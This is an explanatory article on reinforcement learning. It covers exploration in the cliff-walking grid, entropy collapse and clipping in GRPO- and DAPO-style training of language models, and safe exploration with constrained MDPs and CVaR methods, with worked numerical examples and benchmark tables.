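# Exploration and stability in reinforcement learning: risky trials, curricula and catastrophic forgetting

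## How trial-and-error learning works and what can go wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by acting and adjusting to the results. After each action the program receives a number, called the reward, instead of a correct answer, and it has to find the behaviour that earns the highest total reward. Engineers use the method to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models. A drawback compared with learning from a fixed set of examples is that the program has to take an unfamiliar action to find out what it does.

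### The learning loop

The program is the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. At each step the agent observes the state s of the environment (the position of a robot arm, say, or the text of a conversation so far), takes an action a, and receives a reward r and a new state s′. The rule by which it picks actions is its policy, π, nowadays usually a neural network; π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of all rewards from now on:

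G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In an example from Murphy (2024), *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, γ is 0.99 and a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away but 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the agent has a slight incentive to reach the reward sooner.

A value function V(s) gives the return that an agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy. The related function Q(s, a) gives the expected return if the agent first takes action a and follows its policy after that. Q is handier for making decisions, since an agent with accurate Q-values need only take the action with the highest one. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates the Q-values of the best possible policy from experience, and revises one of them after every step:

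Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a better-informed one, which is the reward received plus the best value the agent currently expects from the new state. The step size α sets how much of that difference each update removes. Updating one estimate partly from another in this way is called bootstrapping.

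Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. If θ stands for the parameters of the policy network, the simplest version, which OpenAI's tutorial *Part 3: Intro to Policy Optimization* derives, comes to

θ ← θ + α G ∇ log π(a|s)

where ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction in which to move the parameters so that action a becomes more likely in state s. The larger the return of an episode (one run of the task from start to finish), the harder the update pushes up the probabilities of the actions in it. Most reinforcement training of language models uses some descendant of this rule.

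An agent that always took the best-looking action might never discover that another was better, so designers also have it explore by taking actions with uncertain results to learn from them. Under the most common rule, ε-greedy, the agent takes the best-looking action with probability 1 − ε and a random one with probability ε. Boltzmann exploration instead favors actions with higher estimated rewards, and a temperature setting controls how strongly. Murphy compares the two for a pair of actions, with ε at 0.1 and the temperature at 1. When the estimated rewards are 4.9 and 5.1, the ε-greedy agent takes the worse action 5% of the time and the Boltzmann agent 45%. When they are 1 and 9, the ε-greedy rate is still 5%, while the Boltzmann agent practically never takes the worse action. Because ε-greedy ignores how bad the alternative looks when it picks a random action, an agent near a cliff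 may step off even if it already estimates that doing so would be disastrous.

Policy entropy, −Σ π(a|s) log₂ π(a|s), measures how random a policy's choices are. With four actions, it is 2 bits if all are equally likely, about 0.5 bits for an ε-greedy policy with ε = 0.1, and zero for a policy that always takes the same action. The KL divergence of a policy p from a policy q, Σ p(a) log₂ [p(a)/q(a)], measures how far p is from q, for instance how far training has moved a language model from its starting point. Unlike an ordinary distance, it depends on direction. The divergence of a fully greedy policy from the ε-greedy one is only 0.11 bits, but the divergence in the other direction is infinite because the ε-greedy policy sometimes takes actions that the greedy policy never takes.

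### A learner that makes its own data

In supervised learning, a network learns to reproduce given answers, using data that are fixed before training starts. A reinforcement learner collects its data during training. The standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), points out that the policy determines which state-action pairs the agent visits and updates. A change in behaviour therefore changes what the agent learns next, which changes its behaviour again.

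This loop can help the agent correct its own mistakes. If it overrates an action, it will take that action, receive a lower reward than expected and correct the estimate. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) describes this as a self-correction mechanism that an agent loses when it learns only from data collected by others. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021) devised a way to isolate this effect by pairing two agents. The active agent acts and learns as usual, while the passive one starts from different random weights and trains on exactly the same batches in the same order. The passive agent may overrate an action that the active one does not, and it gets no experience that would correct the error because it never gets to try the action.

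The loop can also magnify an error. A slightly worse policy may lead the agent into worse situations, where it gathers less useful data and so learns an even worse policy. *Contrast with Supervised Learning*, a Tel Aviv University lecture slide, warns that even a slight change to the policy in one place can alter the overall return enormously. The decline can also be hard to notice. In supervised learning, a falling loss (the number that training pushes down) is a good sign, but OpenAI cautions that in policy gradient training the loss stops tracking performance after the first update on a batch of data, so it can fall without limit while the policy gets much worse.

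Reinforcement learning methods differ in whose data they can use. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) defines on-policy methods as those that evaluate and improve the same policy that generates the data. Off-policy methods learn about one policy from data generated by another, such as an older version of the agent or a human demonstrator. Q-learning is off-policy, so it can train on samples from a replay buffer, a store of past transitions (s, a, r, s′). Murphy lists two benefits: the agent can use each transition many times, and random sampling makes training steadier because it mixes transitions from distant moments instead of using consecutive ones, which resemble each other.

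### Three meanings of stability

Researchers use the word "stability" for at least three things, and a method that delivers one may fail at another.

In much of the technical literature, stability means that training does not collapse. The classic threat is the combination of bootstrapping, off-policy data and function approximation, in which a network or other formula estimates the values instead of a table with one entry per case. Sutton and Barto call this combination the deadly triad. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) explains that it can make value estimates grow without bound. A rise in one estimate can raise the target for its next update, and an agent that learns from another policy's data may not visit the relevant states often enough to correct it. The same paper notes that many successful systems combine all three, including the deep Q-networks that learned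 Atari games, so the triad does not always make training fail. Exploration matters here because random actions widen the gap between the policy that gathers the data and the policy being evaluated. Too little exploration is also harmful, as in entropy collapse, where a policy becomes nearly deterministic before it has found good behaviour.

Stability can also mean that the agent keeps the skills it has. In a table, each estimate is stored separately, so updating one leaves the others unchanged. A neural network uses shared weights, so an update for one situation can worsen its output for another. Researchers call the severe form of this catastrophic forgetting. Exploration puts earlier learning at risk because it shifts the agent's experience from old situations to new ones. Learning to avoid a danger creates the same risk, because the agent stops getting experience of that danger.

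For someone standing next to a robot, the most important meaning of stability is that the learning process does no damage. A random exploratory action can break something the moment the agent takes it, even if the training curve looks good. Some mistakes are also traps, meaning that no later action can lead back to good outcomes.

### The cliff-walking grid

A small example from Sutton and Barto shows that sound training can still be far from harmless. The agent moves on a grid, which has 4 rows of 12 cells in the usual implementation. It starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner. The ten cells between them are a cliff. Every move earns −1, except a step into the cliff, which earns −100 and puts the agent back at the start. There is no discounting (γ = 1), and the agent takes a random action 10% of the time.

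The shortest route goes up one row, along the edge and down to the goal, in 13 moves. A route along the top row takes 17. Sutton and Barto ran Q-learning and SARSA, an on-policy relative of Q-learning, on the grid for 500 episodes each. The Q-learning agent learned the route along the edge but kept falling off. The SARSA agent learned a longer route through the upper part of the grid and collected more reward per episode, although only the Q-learning agent had found the values of the best possible policy.

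The settings allow a rough estimate of how often the agent falls and how many points it loses. A random action is equally likely to be any of the four moves, so on each step the agent makes any particular wrong move with a probability of 2.5%. The edge route has eleven places where one wrong move ends in the cliff (the start and the ten cells above the drop). The chance of at least one fall per crossing is therefore about 1 − 0.975¹¹, or 24%. Since every fall sends the agent back to try again, it falls about once in three episodes and loses an average of about 32 points per episode to falls, compared with 13 for the walk itself. On the top-row route, only the start square remains risky, because a fall from the top row takes three wrong downward moves in succession, which has a probability of 1 in 64,000 at any given point.

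The two methods differ in a single term. SARSA's update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where a′ is the action that the agent will really take next, random actions included. (The name spells out the sequence s, a, r, s′, a′.) Imagine that the agent has just stepped onto a cell at the edge. The Q-learning update values that cell by the best move available there, a step to the right, and the possibility of a slip never enters the sum. In the SARSA update the next action is, one time in forty, a step into the cliff, worth less than −100. Over many visits this takes roughly 2.5 points off the value of every edge cell, or 25 points for all ten. The detour along the top row costs 4 extra moves, so the detour wins.

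Both agents' Q-values are correct, but the Q-learning agent's values estimate the return if it stopped exploring at once, while the SARSA agent's values estimate the return if it continues to explore. Q-learning leaves out only the randomness of the agent's own policy. If a gust of wind sometimes pushed the agent over the edge, the falls would appear in the observed next states, and both methods would account for them.

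Off-policy learning can be safer than this. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) tested an off-policy method called G-learning on the same kind of task. G-learning learned to avoid the cliff even better than an on-policy method did. Early in training, it evaluates a policy that prefers paths far from the edge.

Sutton and Barto state that if ε shrinks gradually, so that random actions fade out, both methods end up with the optimal policy, which is the edge route. We can estimate when SARSA switches to it. A route one row above the edge takes 2 extra moves, which lose 2 points, and removes nearly all the danger, while slips along the edge lose about 250ε points on average. These losses are equal at ε = 0.008, so once random actions make up less than about 1% of the total, the SARSA agent also does better at the edge and will move back there if it keeps learning.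 SARSA kept away from the edge only to allow for the agent's own slips, so moving back is correct in a grid without wind, where an agent that never slips cannot fall.

If ε falls too fast, some estimates may stay wrong because the agent no longer takes the actions that would correct them. The guarantee for SARSA requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state indefinitely while its policy approaches the greedy one. One way to do this is to set ε to 1/t, where t increases as training proceeds. Random actions are not always necessary, however. In simulations in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023), a Q-learning agent with no random actions found an optimal policy on a cliff grid, while agents with ε at 0.1 and 0.2 did worse because they fell more often. When every move in a grid is penalized, an agent whose estimates start at zero overrates whatever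 it has not yet tried, so it explores without randomness, but few real tasks are set up this way.

The better choice of agent depends on where it is trained. Engineers often train a Q-learning agent with random actions, then turn those off when the agent is put to use. In a simulator, falls during training only use up computing time, and the finished agent takes 13 moves where a cautious one takes 17. On a real slope, SARSA would have prevented many of the falls during training, but not the early ones, because its agent also has to fall before its estimates reflect the −100.

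## How much randomness an agent needs, and when training collapses

The agents on the cliff grid took a random action one time in ten throughout training. Designers more often start with a high rate and lower it, because an agent that hasn't yet learned good actions loses little by acting randomly. The deep Q-networks that learned Atari games began with entirely random actions, and their designers lowered the rate, ε, to 0.1 over the first million frames.

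Choosing a fixed share of actions at random works badly for language models. At each step, a language model chooses the next token, a word or piece of a word, from a vocabulary of perhaps 150,000. If it picked 1% of its tokens at random, only about one in 23,000 of its 1,000-token answers would contain no random token. Language models therefore explore by sampling from their own probabilities, so a token with probability 0.1 appears one time in ten. Because this randomness is part of the policy, the training that improves the policy can also remove it.

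Designers can also reward an agent for exploring. A novelty bonus adds a term such as β/√N(s) to the reward, where N(s) counts the agent's visits to state s and β sets the size of the bonus. The bonus for the hundredth visit is a tenth of the bonus for the first, which draws the agent to new places and helps when the first real reward is hundreds of steps away. In large environments few states repeat exactly, so designers often replace the count with the error of a network that predicts what the agent will see. A screen of random static then traps the agent, because it stays unpredictable and keeps producing a bonus. Novelty bonuses also don't account for danger, so the agent gets as much for visiting a new ledge as for visiting a new corridor.

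An entropy bonus adds β times the policy entropy to the objective, so the agent gives up some expected reward to keep its choices spread out. A limit on update size keeps a few lucky results from making a spread-out policy narrow in a single round of training, but it doesn't add randomness.

### Clipping, from PPO to DAPO

The most widely used limit comes from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced the method PPO. Let A be the advantage of an action, meaning how much better it turned out than expected, and let ρ be the ratio of its new probability to its old one:

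ρ = π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)

PPO maximises the average of

min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) A]

where the clip function holds ρ between the two bounds and c is usually 0.2. If the action turned out well, A is positive and the objective rises with ρ until ρ reaches 1.2. Beyond that point the objective is flat, so nothing pushes the probability higher. For an action that turned out badly, it goes flat once ρ has fallen to 0.8. The minimum matters when the policy has moved the wrong way. If the ratio of a good action has dropped to 0.7, the unclipped term 0.7A is smaller than 0.8A, so the minimum selects it and the update still pushes the probability back up.

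The clip removes the incentive to push a ratio past the bound, but updates for other actions can still carry it past, since they change the same weights. The clip has no effect on the first update on each new batch, when the old and new policies are identical and ρ is 1. It matters for the later updates, because PPO reuses each batch several times.

PPO normally estimates advantages with a second network that predicts values. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without it. The model answers the same question G times, a program checks each answer, and answer i gets the advantage

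Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token in an answer shares that answer's advantage. If two of eight answers are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. With only one correct answer, the advantages are 2.65 and −0.38, so a rare success counts for more. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

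The clip limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, so it restrains the rise of rare tokens much more than that of common ones. With an upper limit of 1.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one round of updates. A token at 0.9 would have to reach an impossible 1.08 to hit the limit, so the clip never restrains its rise. Even if the rare token were part of a success in every round, it would need 22 rounds to pass 0.5, and a token that rare is often missing from the sample.

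*DAPO* (2025) addresses this with an asymmetric clip, whose limits are usually set to 0.28 above and 0.2 below. A token with probability 0.01 can then rise to 0.0128 in one round and pass one half in 16 rounds. The lower limit stays tight because loosening it would let rare tokens from failed answers disappear faster. DAPO also drops questions whose sampled answers all succeed or all fail and samples other questions to fill the batch, which is a crude way of choosing prompts by difficulty. It also adds a length term to the reward to discourage overlong answers (*Learning from Hard Prompts*, 2026). Verma (2026) reports in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that DAPO beat DeepSeek's R1-Zero model on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, with half the training steps, while a plain GRPO run scored far lower and collapsed.

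### How success narrows the choices

Entropy can collapse early in training. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from Alibaba. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check the answers.) The average entropy per token started at about 0.25, fell sharply in the first 50 steps and soon approached zero. If this figure uses natural logarithms, as is usual in papers on language models, the starting value equals about 0.36 bits. It is low because the preceding text nearly determines most tokens, so the model has a real choice at only a few points. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found higher entropy at words that steer an argument, such as "because" and "however".

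Suppose a model starts 80% of its solutions with algebra and 20% with a diagram, and algebra works more often. Most groups of eight answers include both approaches. Because algebra produces more of the successes, training makes it more likely, even on problems where only a diagram would help. Once the diagram's share has fallen to 2%, 85% of groups contain no diagram, and the model can't be rewarded for a method it never tries. The answers within a group are now so similar that they are all correct on problems algebra solves and all wrong on the others, and in both cases the advantages are zero.

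The mathematics behind this is a little less obvious than the story. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *STARE*, calculated how a small update on one token changes entropy. Reinforcing a likely token lowers entropy and reinforcing an unlikely one raises it; penalising a token does the reverse. Likely tokens appear more often in the sample, which might seem to explain the collapse by itself. But rare tokens have a larger effect each time they appear, and if success had nothing to do with the choice of token, the two effects would cancel exactly on average. The collapse needs a correlation between what the model already prefers and what succeeds. A formula that Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Exploration via Unified Entropy Control for Reinforcement Learning*, take from earlier work makes this explicit for an idealised policy update with step size η:

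change in entropy ≈ −η · Cov[log π(a|s), A(s, a)]

The covariance is positive when likely actions have high advantages, so a pretrained model loses entropy largely because the actions it already favors are often good. Luo and colleagues add that the process reinforces itself, because each fall in entropy makes the rare tokens that could reverse it even rarer.

The clip causes less of the entropy collapse than DAPO's remedy might suggest. Xu and colleagues also ran GRPO with a single update per batch, where ρ is always 1 and the clip never acts, and entropy collapsed in almost the same way. The tight upper limit did not cause the collapse in that run, though a looser one can slow such a collapse.

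Cui and colleagues (2025) fitted a curve to the relation between entropy H and reward R, which Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, quote as

R = −a · exp(H) + b

with a and b as fitted constants. Reward rises as entropy falls, up to a ceiling of b − a when entropy reaches zero. A run that starts at an entropy of 0.25 has made half of its possible gain by the time entropy reaches 0.13. If the curve holds, engineers can estimate the ceiling early in a run, and a model that has used up its entropy has no further reward to gain. Chen and colleagues also cite a proof by Shen (2025) that, without entropy control, the size of the policy gradient is at most 2H, so learning slows to a halt as entropy vanishes.

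The curve was fitted to runs in which nobody controlled entropy, so it does not establish that entropy must fall for reward to rise. Luo and colleagues trained the same Qwen model for 5,000 steps while holding entropy near 0.3. Its accuracy on AIME problems was still rising after step 1,000, where accuracy in the uncontrolled run had peaked.

Low entropy is not always a sign of harm either. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the runs with the lowest entropy had the highest training reward. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) rewards only low entropy, without checking answers for correctness, and reports better reasoning. Concentrating on a model's most likely answers can help when those answers are good. It may also make the model overconfident, since *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) associates more severe collapse with a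 worse match between confidence and accuracy.

### When entropy grows too far

When Xu and colleagues added an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.01, entropy began to climb out of control after about 400 steps, and the answers became much longer and less constrained. One likely reason is that the reward signal weakens as more questions get answers that are all right or all wrong, while the bonus continues to push entropy up. On its own, the bonus would make every token in the vocabulary equally likely.

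The best checkpoint from that run still had a higher average accuracy than plain GRPO, 47.8% against 45.5%. But on the 2024 AIME, it solved only 50.1% of the problems in at least one of 32 attempts, against 59.8% for the collapsed GRPO model. The added randomness had not given it more ways to reach an answer. Entropy rises with stray words as well as with different methods of proof, and stray words do lasting damage in a long answer because every later token builds on them.

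Verma describes a search agent that failed in both ways. In one run, its entropy collapsed at step 30. Versions two and three fell into what Verma calls the entropy-explosion trap, and raising the upper clip limit alone did not fix version four.

### Controlling entropy in both directions

Several 2026 methods try to hold entropy in a useful range. Xu and colleagues estimate how much each token's update will raise or lower entropy and add up the two sides. If U is the total upward push and D the total downward push, they compute

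λ = (D − U) / (D + U)

and multiply the upward updates by 1 + λ and the downward ones by 1 − λ. With D = 3 and U = 1, λ is 0.5, and both sides come to 1.5. The average value of λ during training was only about 0.001, so the overall imbalance behind the collapse was small. Fixing λ at that average did not help, however: the model scored 49.8%, against 50.1% for the same training without any rescaling. The correction had to follow each batch.

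Luo and colleagues came to a similar view of the imbalance. Their method, STARE, ranks tokens by surprisal, −ln p, which is high for unlikely tokens. When average entropy falls below 0.3, it multiplies the advantage of the most surprising 10% of tokens in successful answers by 1.1, and it stops once entropy recovers. When the multiplier was applied regardless of entropy, even 1.01 slowed the collapse, while 2 or more made entropy diverge.

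UEC-RL, the method of Wang and colleagues, adds randomness only when every answer in a group is wrong. The model then tries the question again with more attempts and a higher sampling temperature. A replay buffer feeds successful answers back into training, which lowers entropy again. The two parts depend on each other. On Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams, removing the extra exploration lowered the score by 5.0 points and removing the replay lowered it by 5.9. Removing either one left the method slightly below plain GRPO.

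Chen and colleagues instead change the clipping limits during training, and make them wider for rare tokens than for likely ones. Their best-performing schedule for the Qwen mathematics model loosens the upper limit in the first half of training to raise entropy, then loosens the lower limit in the second half to reduce it.

| Work | Model | Test | GRPO baseline | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
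| Xu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | average of 6 mathematics sets | 45.5% | 52.4% |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | same 6 sets | 44.8% | 51.9% |
| Luo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | 37.1% | 44.2% |
| Luo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2025 | 17.7% | 23.8% |
| Luo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B-Base | average of 6 mathematics sets | 56.1% | 60.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | average of 7 text sets | 50.3% | 53.6% |
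| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | same 7 sets | 45.2% | 46.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | Geometry3K | 50.8% | 55.4% |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | 24.4% | 33.1% |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | AIME 2024 | 15.9% | 17.0% |

The gains are consistent, but readers cannot use the table to rank the methods. On the Minerva benchmark, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.9% in Xu and colleagues' tests and 47.3% in Wang and colleagues', so the way a model is tested can affect its score more than any of the training methods. Relative improvements can also mislead. Wang and colleagues advertise a 37.9% relative improvement on Geometry3K, which is how much larger UEC-RL's gain was than GRPO's. The untrained model scored 38.4%, GRPO added 12.3 points and UEC-RL added 17.0.

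It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from entropy. Xu and colleagues gained 6.9 points on the 7B model, but 4.6 of those came from switching to one update per batch with a higher learning rate, which did not prevent the collapse. Only 2.3 came from balancing entropy. There is also no single right level of entropy. Luo and colleagues chose 0.3, while Wang and colleagues suggest values around 0.5 and warn that the settings needed to reach a good level vary by task.

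### New solutions or more reliable old ones

A dispute about what this kind of training does underlies the work on entropy. Researchers measure its effects with pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in one attempt, and pass@k, the share it solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At p = 0.01, that chance is 72% over 128 attempts. A large k therefore reveals solutions that a model can produce but rarely does.

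*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared trained models with the base models they came from. If training taught new reasoning, the trained model should solve problems that the base model fails even with many attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem (pass@1), but the base models overtook them with more attempts, and already produced correct answers within 128 or 1,024 attempts. On this evidence, reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at what it could already do, but the model loses some rarer solutions. In the chapter "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand", Verma reaches the same conclusion.

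A two-problem example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose training raises the model's solve rate on the first problem from 30% to 95% but lowers it on the second from 1% to 0.01%. Average pass@1 rises from 15.5% to 47.5%, but average pass@128 falls from 86% to 51% because the trained model rarely solves the second problem even in 128 attempts.

Critics object that a high pass@k can come from lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would solve 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts. The original study partly addressed this by checking mathematical solutions by hand and including programming tasks, where unit tests make a lucky pass much less likely. Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. They reported that, by this measure, trained models stayed ahead at every k.

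Others argue that the usual training runs are too short. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps, with a KL penalty to keep it near a reference model that they reset periodically. They reported higher pass@k than the base model across a wide range of k, including on tasks where the base model failed every attempt. This is more direct evidence for new abilities than a higher pass@1 would be, though the base model might still have succeeded with more attempts.

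Most of the relevant comparisons of the 2026 remedies leave out the base model, so they do not settle whether better control of entropy adds solutions that the base model lacked. With 64 attempts per problem on AIME 2024, Xu and colleagues' method solved 68.4% and plain GRPO 65.6%, a difference of less than one problem in 30. The asymmetric clip solved 63.3% and the entropy bonus 54.9%, both fewer than the collapsed GRPO model. Luo and colleagues found higher pass@32 than their own baseline throughout training. Better control of entropy can evidently save some solutions that GRPO would lose.

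Whether a model can learn a hard problem may depend on what else it practises. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, fewer than one in a thousand groups of eight attempts will include a success, and with GRPO the model learns nothing from the other groups. Direct practice on that problem is therefore almost useless at first. If the model gets better at related problems, its chance of solving the hard one may rise until successes appear in its samples. A long run on varied tasks gives this more time to happen than a short run on one kind of problem.

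## Putting limits on risky exploration

Entropy bonuses and clips control how much an agent varies its actions, regardless of the harm those actions do. On the cliff grid, the only deterrent was the penalty for a fall, which the agent traded off against a longer route. If the penalty is too low, the agent accepts falls in exchange for speed, and if it is too high, the agent may avoid the whole area. Designers often know how much harm they can accept but not which penalty would produce that amount.

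### Separating cost from reward

A constrained Markov decision process (constrained MDP) lets the designer state the acceptable amount directly. Eitan Altman set out the framework in a 1999 book. After each action the agent receives a reward r and a separate cost c, which might be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The task is to find the policy π that

maximises J_r(π) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], subject to J_c(π) = E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

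where E stands for the average over all the ways an episode can go and d is the limit. If a robot incurs a cost of 1 when it falls over and the episode then ends, J_c without discounting is the probability of a fall, so d = 0.01 allows one fall in a hundred episodes.

Many algorithms handle the limit with the Lagrangian method, which turns it into a penalty whose size changes during training. The method combines reward and cost into one objective:

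L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d)

The multiplier λ is never negative. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe it as the price of breaking the limit. Training alternates between two steps. The agent first improves its policy using r − λc as its reward. The algorithm then measures the average cost of the new policy and adjusts the price:

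λ ← max(0, λ + α (J_c(π) − d))

The price rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route, with a reward of 10 and an average cost of 9, or a slow one, with a reward of 6 and a cost of 4, and the limit on average cost is 5. The slow route becomes the better choice when λ passes 0.8, because 10 − 9λ is then less than 6 − 4λ. If λ starts at 0 and α is 0.03, each round on the fast route adds 0.12 to λ, so the robot exceeds the limit for seven rounds before it switches. Each round on the slow route subtracts 0.03, so after two rounds λ is 0.78 and the robot returns to the fast route. From then on, it takes the fast route in one round out of five, which gives an average cost of exactly 5.

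The early violations occur because λ rises only after the robot has broken the limit. A larger α would shorten this phase but make λ swing more widely afterwards. The designer could start with a high λ, but the agent still has to incur some costs before it can learn which actions cause them. A neural network also needs many updates to respond to a new value of λ, so the delay is usually longer than in this example. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that standard algorithms for constrained MDPs ensure safety only once training has converged.

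### Rare disasters and the worst tail

Even a policy that meets its cost limit can cause rare disasters, because the limit applies to the average. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) studies this in GuardedMaze, a small grid with two routes to a goal and a cost limit of 5. The short route crosses a block where a guard is sometimes present. Crossing the block has a cost of 2 without the guard and 20 with the guard, and the agent can't tell in advance whether the guard will be there. The long route always has a cost of 4, but it earns less reward because it takes more moves.

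If the guard is present in 15% of episodes, the average cost of the short route is 0.85 × 2 + 0.15 × 20 = 4.7. This is within the limit, so the agent should take the short route, even though about one episode in seven will cost four times the limit.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) replaces the overall average with the average of the worst outcomes. If C is the total cost of an episode, the constraint becomes

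CVaR_α(C) = E[C | C is among the worst fraction α of outcomes] ≤ d

where α is now the size of the tail. With α at 5%, the worst outcomes on the short route all involve the guard, so their average is 20 and the route breaks the limit. The long route still costs 4, so it becomes the right answer.

A limit on CVaR can also allow the short route if the guard is rare enough. If the guard appears in a fraction p of episodes and p is below 5%, the worst 5% of episodes include some without the guard, and the average cost across that 5% is 2 + 360p. The short route therefore meets the CVaR limit if the guard appears in fewer than one episode in 120. It meets the limit on average cost if the guard appears in up to one episode in six.

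The tail is also harder to estimate than the average, since only 5% of episodes fall in it. An agent needs to learn the distribution of costs, and may have to meet the guard many times before its estimate is reliable. For harm that must not happen even once, designers can require the cost to stay under a limit at every step, as with the maximum torque of a robot arm. Kushwaha and colleagues describe such limits as much harder to handle than limits on total cost, and note that many algorithms rely on external safety mechanisms to enforce them.

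### When caution stops learning

A limit on the tail rules out more policies than a limit on the average, and an agent may end up avoiding the safe ones too. McCarthy and colleagues trained an existing CVaR method, Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), ten times in each version of the maze. Six runs found the long route when the guard was present in 15% of episodes, but only three did when it was present in 10%. The failed runs typically got stuck in a policy that took neither route. The penalty for this is fairly small, because an agent that never reaches the goal loses one point for each of the first 32 steps and nothing after that.

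McCarthy and colleagues attribute the failures to overestimates of the long route's cost. Trial and error does not correct this mistake, because an agent that overestimates an action's cost avoids that action and collects no evidence against its estimate.

Their remedy is Optimistic Risk-averse Actor-Critic (ORAC), which collects data with a separate, more optimistic policy. It trains several networks to predict cost, each from different random starting weights, and treats disagreement between them as a sign of inexperience. It does the same for reward. The exploring policy then uses

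R̂ = mean reward estimate + β_R × standard deviation
Ĉ = mean cost estimate − β_C × standard deviation

and shifts its actions towards higher values of R̂ − λ̄Ĉ, where λ̄ = max(0, λ − (d − Ĉ)). A limit on KL divergence keeps the shift small, and the permitted shift shrinks to zero over the course of training.

If two networks estimate the tail cost of the long route at 4 and 8, their mean of 6 is over the limit. But with β_C = 2, the setting for this maze, the optimistic estimate is 6 − 2 × 2 = 2. If λ is 1, the weight λ̄ falls to zero, and cost does not discourage the agent from exploring the route. Once the agent has taken it a few times, both estimates should settle near 4. If both networks estimate the tail cost of the short route at 20, they agree, so nothing is subtracted and λ̄ is 16. Optimism therefore has the most effect where the agent has little experience, and that would include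 a dangerous route it had not yet tried.

ORAC found the long route in all ten runs with the 15% guard and in eight of ten with the 10% guard. McCarthy and colleagues also report that it needed fewer training steps than WCSAC, 230,000 against 308,000 in the 15% setting, but they counted every failed run as 500,000 steps. Without the failures, WCSAC averaged about 180,000 steps, fewer than ORAC. In the 10% setting, leaving out the failures gives about 250,000 for WCSAC and 204,000 for ORAC. ORAC's clearer advantage is that it got stuck less often. It was also helped by a small bonus that the researchers had placed in one corner of the maze to encourage exploration of the long route.

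They then compared the methods on three larger simulated tasks. In PointGoal1 a robot drives to a goal around obstacles, and in PointButton1 it must press the correct button while some obstacles move. Each unsafe step in these two tasks adds 1 to the cost, so the cost counts violations in an episode of up to 400 steps. In CityLearn the agent manages a building's temperature and electricity use for a simulated month with random power cuts, and the cost reflects departures from a comfortable temperature. SAC-Lagrangian, the third method in the table, limits only the average cost. The tail is the worst 25% of episodes in the first two tasks and the worst 5% in CityLearn.

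| Task and limit | Method | Reward | Average cost | Average cost in the tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, limit 10 | SAC-Lagrangian | 35.1 | 15.5 | 31.0 |
| PointGoal1, limit 10 | WCSAC | 32.1 | 3.9 | 10.6 |
| PointGoal1, limit 10 | ORAC | 32.8 | 3.9 | 10.0 |
| PointButton1, limit 10 | SAC-Lagrangian | 14.6 | 19.7 | 36.1 |
| PointButton1, limit 10 | WCSAC | 10.1 | 4.7 | 11.4 |
| PointButton1, limit 10 | ORAC | 11.2 | 4.7 | 12.7 |
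| CityLearn, limit 720 | SAC-Lagrangian | −605.9 | 772.6 | 861.2 |
| CityLearn, limit 720 | WCSAC | −1417.6 | 623.3 | 699.7 |
| CityLearn, limit 720 | ORAC | −1299.3 | 629.6 | 702.8 |

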